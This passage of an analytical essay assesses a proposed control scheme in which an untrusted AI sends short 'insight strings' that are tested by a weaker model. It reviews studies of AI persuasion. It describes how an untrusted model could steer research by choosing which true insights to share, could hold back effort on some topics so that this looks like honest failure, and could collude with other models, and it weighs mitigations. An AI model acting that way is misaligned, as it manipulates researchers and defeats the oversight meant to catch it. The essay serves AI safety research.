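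Later work confirmed that this kind of steering works on people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which algorithms tried to bias the choices of 3,521 people under the same limit of 25 payouts per side. According to *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), optimising the payouts against a mathematical model of how people learn worked best.

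People in these games had no reason to suspect an opponent, and they were playing for cents. Scientists reading a message from an AI they distrust would be more careful and would have much more to lose.

### What makes language models persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. The model tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

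Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Information about the person added less than half a point.

The models also became less accurate when they packed in more claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. An AI can evidently persuade people without lying, so a test that catches false statements wouldn't remove most of its influence.

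Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

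The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, but the limited version wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is the best direct evidence that limiting how much an AI can write makes it less persuasive. However, the limited version still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

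When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Readers of insight strings could therefore protect themselves by waiting before they make any decision they can't reverse, though waiting wouldn't help against a bad method they had already started to use.

### What happens when the text is short

These were conversations, and even the limited AI wrote about 350 words in each. An insight string is about 15 words, and the reader can't reply. Persuasion researchers rarely test anything that brief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, the AI in one condition had to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive", but it wrote 588 words per conversation.

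A single message is less persuasive than a conversation, but the gap is smaller than the difference in length would suggest. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read one 200-word message instead of talking with the AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the single messages moved opinions by about 7 points. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomized trial, one AI message and a longer chatbot conversation both increased people's intention to get screened, with no significant difference between them.

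| What people read | Words from the AI | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation (2026 experiments) | about 1,900 | about 14 points |
| Conversation with short, slow replies (2026 experiments) | about 350 | about 10 points |
| One message (2025 experiments) | 200 | about 7 points |
| One insight string | about 15 | unknown |

The rows come from different experiments with different models and issues, so the comparison is only rough, but the single message used about a tenth as many words as the full conversation and had about half the effect. The first few sentences seem to account for a disproportionate share of the effect, so a text 13 times shorter than the single message may have more than one-thirteenth of its effect.

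Even smaller messages can change a judgement when people are unsure. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's one-bit answer to the same question. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. But they had little other information, and the judgement didn't matter to them.

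Short writing suggestions are probably a better comparison. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues had people write about a social issue while an AI with a hidden slant offered to complete their sentences. The two experiments had 2,582 participants and covered issues including the death penalty and (as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) whether felons should be allowed to vote. Participants' views moved towards the AI's. An earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), found a similar but small effect on whether people thought social media was good for society.

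Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias in the AI's suggestions, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent their views from shifting. The suggestions also changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers suggest this is because people had written the biased opinions themselves, which is known to affect what people believe.

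If this explanation is right, it counts against the safety of insight strings. A 15-word string leaves the reader to work out the rest, and people may trust a conclusion more when they have reached it themselves. A label saying the string came from an untrusted model might not make them much more careful. But each participant saw a series of suggestions while writing, and a scientist usually has more ways to check an idea than someone writing about the death penalty does.

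None of these experiments measures what an expert does after reading a single string of about 15 words that a capable AI selected for its effect on the reader. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with harmless aims. For example, an AI could try to get programmers to choose one of two equally good libraries, using only strings that also help them with a task. Until someone runs this experiment, nobody will know whether the influence of such strings is closer to zero or to that of the 200-word messages.

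### Choosing among true insights

If the untrusted model has many true and useful insights to choose from, it can send the ones that serve its own aims when people use them. It may not need to persuade anyone of anything false.

Suppose an untrusted AI has 1,000 insights about machine learning that would each raise the checking model's score by 15 points. Half would help people understand what AI systems are doing, and half would make AI systems cheaper to train. The AI's goal is for many more copies of itself to exist. People have time to read 20 strings this year, so it sends 20 about cheaper training. All 20 are true and produce real gains, and the readers are pleased with them. But by the end of the year, the field has become much better at building AI systems without understanding them any better.

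Readers can't detect this steering from the score gain, because the strings that the model held back would have scored just as well. They can't detect it by checking each string either. If they knew that half the available insights were about training, 20 in a row about training would be very suspicious, because a random draw would produce that less than once in a million times. But they don't know what the model could have sent, and perhaps most of the insights short enough to send are about making training cheaper.

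This harm arises only if the model's objective extends beyond its next score, which is why earlier designs were meant to confine an oracle's reward to a single episode. The harm also depends on how much choice the model has. With 1,000 equally good strings, it has about ten bits of free choice per string. If people raised the required gain until only eight strings qualified, it would have three bits. A higher threshold therefore helps somewhat but yields fewer insights.

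Some evidence suggests that selecting which information people see can by itself influence them. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, people searched for information about whether sexual orientation is inborn or chosen, and the results favoured one side. The number of people who took the favoured side rose from 135 to 159, a fairly modest effect.

Selecting among an AI's own messages can have a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small Llama model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a conversation, and a second model sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing one reply out of 12 takes less than four bits, and doing so at each turn raised the average shift in opinion from about 6 points to 9. The same method added less than one point with the leading commercial models of the time, perhaps because their replies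 were more alike.

In both cases, selection changed what people believed. The insight-string version may be more effective because people only have to use what works, without changing their beliefs.

### Drawing strings at random

An untrusted model that writes the strings can steer readers even if it doesn't choose which ones they see. If the loop collects 1,000 strings that pass the benchmark and shows people 20 of them at random, the model can make all 1,000 about cheaper training, and then the random draw makes no difference. Random selection would work well if the strings were a fair sample of the insights that exist.

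People could let a trusted source write the strings instead, but there would still be the problem that no trusted source would come up with the most valuable ones. The test would also still be a form of selection. If one string in a million passes, the average harm from a passing string can be up to a million times the average across all the source's strings. This is the earlier quantilizer bound, with the pass rate in place of q.

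Randomising the questions seems more promising. People could list the topics they want insights on, draw 20 at random and ask for one string on each. The model could then no longer decide which topics get attention. But it could still give its best ideas on some topics and weak ones, or none, on others. To users, this would look just like an honest failure, as it did when copies of the AI withheld proofs from Christiano's filter.

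### Asking several models

People could detect some withholding by asking several models that different companies trained separately. If one model produces nothing useful on a topic and another produces a string that brings a 15-point gain, the first is worth investigating. It might be withholding or just less capable, and a pattern across many topics would help show which.

Using several models also helps protect against rare dangerous insights. Suppose ten of the 1,000 insights serve the private aims of one model, and ten serve those of another. If the aims are unrelated, the two sets have 0.1 insights in common on average, so about 90% of the time no insight serves both models' private aims. People could read only the insights that both models propose, with a trusted model judging whether two differently worded strings express the same idea.

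Requiring models to agree doesn't fix a biased selection of topics, because a model can block any insight by leaving it out. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 insights are about cheaper training. If a hostile model lists those 500 and an honest model lists 500 of the 1,000 at random, the lists share about 250 insights, all about cheaper training. Taking an equal number of strings from each model works better against this bias. If one model in five is hostile, it then controls only a fifth of what people read, but people lose the protection that agreement gave them.

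Both approaches require the models' aims to be independent, and this is doubtful. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models could go wrong in similar ways. Some insights would also suit many different aims, since almost any AI with long-term goals might benefit from cheaper computing power or from people watching it less closely. Five such models could therefore all favour the same strings without communicating.

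### Readers who can't release the AI

Another precaution is to choose readers who have no control over the AI. Earlier oracle designs guard mainly against outputs that lead people to let the oracle out. If the reader is a mathematician with no access to the AI's computers, even a perfectly persuasive message can't directly get the AI released. Research on limited messages supports this approach, since a sender can only choose among the actions its receiver can take. Restricting what readers can do may protect people more reliably than shortening the string by a few tokens.

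But the insight is useless unless readers are free to run experiments, write programs and publish results. They can also talk to the people who do control the AI, and a message could give them an honest reason to do so, such as a promising result that needs more computing power to confirm.

Separating readers from controllers does very little to stop an untrusted model from steering people by choosing which true insights to share. In the example of cheaper training, the harm comes from people across the field using published results that work. Those people never saw the model's messages, and they have no reason to distrust a method they can test themselves. If the original readers recorded which results came from the model, someone could at least periodically review them together and ask whom the whole collection helps.

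## Which problems suit the scheme?

How much harm a string can do and how well people can test it depend on the field it concerns. People choose that field before the untrusted model writes anything, but sudo's write-up doesn't specify which one they should choose. A problem is suitable only if a program can check whether a solution works, the useful idea fits in a few words, and a correct solution isn't dangerous in itself.

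### Problems a program can mark

Pure mathematics is probably the best candidate because people can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People could state a theorem in Lean and ask the checking model to prove it with and without the string. If the theorem is an open problem, the checking model can't have memorised a proof, and the string is too short to contain one. The earlier test with many unaided attempts works especially well here because the model is very unlikely to guess a valid proof, so a single theorem could be enough to show that the string helped.

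OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows how much of research mathematics Lean can check so far. The manuscripts came from an unreleased model's evaluation on about 4,000 problems and cover 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, but adds that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

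Without Lean, people must spend time checking a proof. When OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

Even a proof that passes in Lean may not be the one people read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean version doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but people who read the paper are following an argument that no program has checked. The insight-string loop has a small advantage because people read the same string that the checking model used. They could still misunderstand why it worked, so a trusted model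 should check whether the new proof uses the idea in the string.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area and found only seven notable. People who run the loop can avoid this problem by picking the theorems themselves.

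Programming is the other obvious field, although the flawed coding benchmarks described earlier show how much work a reliable test takes.

### Research without an answer key

Many of the questions people most want help with have no agreed way to test an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

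The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, but they tested them on small or artificial data sets and gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Two questions are a small sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and newer models may do better.

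A message such as "Don't abandon a good hypothesis after one small experiment" might have helped, although the agents had already found ways to stop early when the researchers told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

Testing such a string properly would also take too much money and expert time for a loop that needs thousands of tests. Suppose the string raises the share of acceptable papers from 40% to 55%, the same gain as in the running example. People would need about 170 papers written with the string and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level. At up to $3,000 each, the papers would take up to about $1 million in credits for one string, and an expert would have to spend days on every paper.

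AI reviewers are much cheaper, but an untrusted model could learn to please them. In the experiment, one external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and both agents cited the lenient review in their final reports. Ordinary peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two committees judging the same conference submissions disagreed on about a quarter of them.

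In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the parts that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. Conceptual work, such as deciding what it would mean for a very capable AI to be safe, is harder to evaluate. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he suggests that the more checkable research could help automate the rest. For the insight-string loop, this would mean working out how to detect a deliberately planted flaw in a model before asking what a safe superintelligence would look like.

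Strategic problems suit the scheme even less. A government that wants advice on an AI treaty can't try the treaty a thousand times with different strings, and it may not learn for decades whether the advice was good. The checking model could play a simulated negotiation, but a higher score would show only that the string helps in the simulation.

### Checking an idea and producing one

Researchers disagree about how well people can check work they couldn't have produced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI output capable of saving the world is one people could check well enough to use safely. He reasons that such an output would be valuable because it used facts people don't know, and that people couldn't work out all its effects in advance because those effects would depend on the same facts. He adds that an AI whose plans people fully understand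 must be much weaker than people are in the same field.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in virtually every field, checking research and development is much easier than producing it. Jan Leike claims in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that this also holds for alignment research. John Wentworth's main disagreement with Christiano, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, seems to be about how easy checking is.

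Kirgis and colleagues offer some evidence for Christiano's side. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents couldn't write a paper without them. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

The dispute is partly about what a check has to establish. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They couldn't see from the design why the air comes out cold, but they could build one and feel the air. Checking that something works is often easy, as Christiano says, but it can be very hard to rule out other effects. CFC gases cooled rooms and refrigerators for about forty years before anyone discovered that they could damage the ozone layer.

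The benchmark in the insight-string loop performs only the easier check. The harder one depends on whether readers come to understand the string. A mathematician who reads "Try a generating function" works through every later step themselves and ends up understanding the result as well as if the idea had been their own. Someone who reads "Add compound X to the mixture" is left like the people with the air conditioner. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against the second kind of advice, so the scheme is better suited to fields where people can turn a hint into an argument of their own.

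### How much of a discovery fits in a line

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best precedent for readable machine discoveries. It had a language model propose short programs, scored them automatically, and asked the model to improve on the best ones. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, the problem of finding the largest number of points that can be chosen from a grid with three positions in each dimension without any three lying on a line (where lines may wrap around the edges). According to TensorFeed, FunSearch raised the lower bound in eight dimensions from 496 points to 512 in December 2023.

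The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, so listing which 512 belong to the set takes about 2,600 bits. A machine-written program of perhaps 20 lines generates all 512, and people can read it. The researchers noticed symmetries in some of the best programs, which taught them something new about the problem. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and found better ones.

Twenty lines of code are still several times longer than an insight string. A hint such as "Look for sets that stay the same when you swap certain coordinates" would have supplied the symmetry, which was the part people reused, and left the search to a computer. Later systems use longer texts. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can work on programs of hundreds of lines. Kirgis and colleagues list it among systems that depend on automatic evaluation, so it meets the condition on marking. But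 people may find its programs harder to learn from.

Most of OpenAI's recent results are at the other extreme. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a document from August 2026 that takes 249 pages for ten results, or about 25 pages each. In October, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that an expert found one of the 722 manuscripts, on a favourite problem of his, unintelligible. The mathematician Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single AI proof, according to Bañuelos's *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (2026).

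For some of these results, a few words could have given people much of the benefit. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has already inspired further work. TensorFeed notes that it used class field towers, a tool from number theory that someone working on the geometry of points would have had little reason to consider. Given the four-word message "Try class field towers", a specialist in number theory would have known where to look, though they would still have had to find the construction. Most geometers would have learned nothing from it.

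Counterexamples are another promising group. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 results, or 21%. Someone who has spent years trying to prove a false conjecture would gain a lot from the message "It's false." If experts gave the conjecture a 90% chance of being true, that message carries only log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. But the loop can test a bare claim like this only if the checking model then finds the counterexample.

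A bare answer can be useful even when nobody understands the reasons for it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. The result removed some technical difficulties in his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which still had to be checked. When people only want to know whether a statement is true, Christiano's yes-or-no filter or a Lean certificate is a more natural tool than an insight string.

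Knowing the answer can also have a drawback. According to Bañuelos, the mathematician Terence Tao compares it to a film spoiler, because people explore a problem less richly once they know a solution exists.

One-line hints are less suited to the general proofs, which are most of the collection. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas and the string supplies one. If each of the other nine would occur to the checking model half the time, it would find all nine in only about one attempt in 500. A benchmark that gives credit only for complete proofs would therefore show almost no gain, and the loop would probably discard a good idea. Partial credit for intermediate steps would help, but someone would have to know the steps. The loop works best on problems that are only one idea away from a solution, and nobody has worked out how many of the 372 results were like that.

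This matters because much of the value of such results lies in what people can do with the ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas could do new things with them, some of them practical.

### Short programs from a system that knows only logic

Hobson's *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* proposes a way to get short, readable results about AI itself. People would train a model solely to prove or disprove formal statements. They would type in definitions, starting from the basic axioms of set theory, and the training program would generate random statements for the model to practise on. Once they had defined how computer programs behave, they could ask the model "Will program X do Y?" as they would any other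 formal question.

People would then give the untrusted model a toy problem and ask for short programs that solve it and have many short, provable theorems about them. To screen out trivial theorems, they would train a second version of the model with 10% as many parameters and ignore anything the smaller model could prove. They would read the remaining programs and theorems, hoping to learn something deep about how AI works.

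The smaller model's role is almost the opposite of the checking model's in sudo's scheme. Hobson discards whatever the weak model can do alone, while sudo keeps whatever the weak model can do with help. The two tests would work well together. People could keep a theorem only if the small model can't prove it alone but can prove harder theorems once given it.

Hobson's model would learn very little about human psychology or the machine it runs on, so it would have little to manipulate people with. But a short program can still be hard to understand, and someone can read all twenty lines of one without knowing why they work. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, wrote a doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a program, using transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained code.

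The programs might also be designs for AI systems. Hobson warns that it is "ABSOLUTELY NOT SAFE" to run them with a lot of computing power, and recommends having nothing installed that could run them. This precaution would protect people from a program that does harm by itself, but not from a reader who understands a powerful design and builds it elsewhere.

### Correct ideas that do harm

Christiano's proof filter was meant to stop the AI from choosing which solution people received. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he noted that people could still be in trouble if a typical solution was harmful. For example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. People would then still receive a disastrous cure even if the AI had no influence over the choice.

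Let h be the share of correct solutions that would do serious harm. (The earlier counting argument used f for the share of all messages, useful or not.) If people receive one correct solution at random, the chance of serious harm is h. If n solutions pass the test, the harmful ones are scattered independently among them, and a hostile AI sends the worst, the chance rises to

1 − (1 − h)^n.

| Share of correct solutions that do serious harm | The AI has no choice | It chooses among 100 | It chooses among 1,000 |
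|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A shorter string reduces n. At best, it returns people to the situation in the column where the AI has no choice, and it can't reduce the risk below h.

A very short idea can also be powerful. In 1939, physicists found that when a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more than one neutron on average. The finding fits in one sentence, it was true, and nobody had chosen it to manipulate anyone. It led to both nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

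The conditions can conflict. Factoring large numbers is one of the easiest tasks to mark, but a fast general method would break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments. A string that taught people such a method would score well and be dangerous for the same reason, so testing whether it contains real insight would not make it safe.

Pure mathematics is usually safer, but people may not know in advance what a result makes possible. On October 26, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any algorithm for a certain problem must be. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the AI's output so that experts could start working out what the result means. It would be more careful to ask a few experts what a solution would allow before giving the problem to the loop.

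The table gives a rough judgement of how some fields meet the three conditions.

| Field | Can a program mark success? | Could the idea fit in a line? | Is a typical solution safe to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems in pure mathematics | Yes, if someone states them in Lean | Sometimes | Usually |
| Ordinary programming | Mostly | Often | Usually |
| Finding flaws in AI models | Yes, for planted flaws | Often | Mostly, if the people responsible can fix them |
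| Conceptual alignment research | No | Perhaps | Unclear, since it may also help people build more capable AI |
| Strategy | No | Often | Often not |
| Breaking encryption | Yes | Perhaps | No |

### How much stronger the untrusted model should be

One commenter on sudo's post thought the technique would still be useful if the stronger model wasn't much more powerful than the weaker one. A small gap makes nearly every danger less serious, because the untrusted model would be worse at finding flaws in the benchmark, predicting how the checking model reacts to odd phrases, and hiding harmful advice in a useful string. Yudkowsky also thinks confinement can work only if the AI is relatively weak.

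However, a slightly stronger model may have little to teach. In the experiment with financial documents described earlier, lessons from GPT-5.1 helped DeepSeek-V3.1 barely more than the lessons DeepSeek drew itself. Small gains could still be enough for some purposes. Leike, for example, wants only to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than people can, which is a much more modest goal than solving everything at once.

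People could keep the gap small by switching to a stronger checking model as the untrusted model improves. Christiano doubts that any fixed reward would be safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to pursue as hard as possible, and is most optimistic about rewards that get smarter along with the AI. In the loop, the reward is the score gain, and a stronger checking model would make that reward smarter. But people would have less reason to trust a stronger checking model, and they would have to keep finding harder problems.

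The checking model also has to be strong enough to act on a hint, and in research mathematics it may not be. Information Age reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right, or it may have failed to follow a correct argument.

The commenter's rule also treats capability as a single quantity. AlphaZero is far better at chess than any grandmaster, yet nobody worries that it will manipulate people, because its abilities are limited to chess. A model's skill in the relevant field makes it useful, but the danger comes from its separate ability to mislead its readers and exploit its tests. The ideal untrusted model would be far better than people at mathematics but contain almost no information about them.

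A general language model is a poor fit because it learns from an enormous amount of writing by and about people. Hobson's system is much closer to the ideal, but it couldn't write an insight string in English because it would never have learned the language. A trusted model or a mathematician would have to translate its theorems into English.
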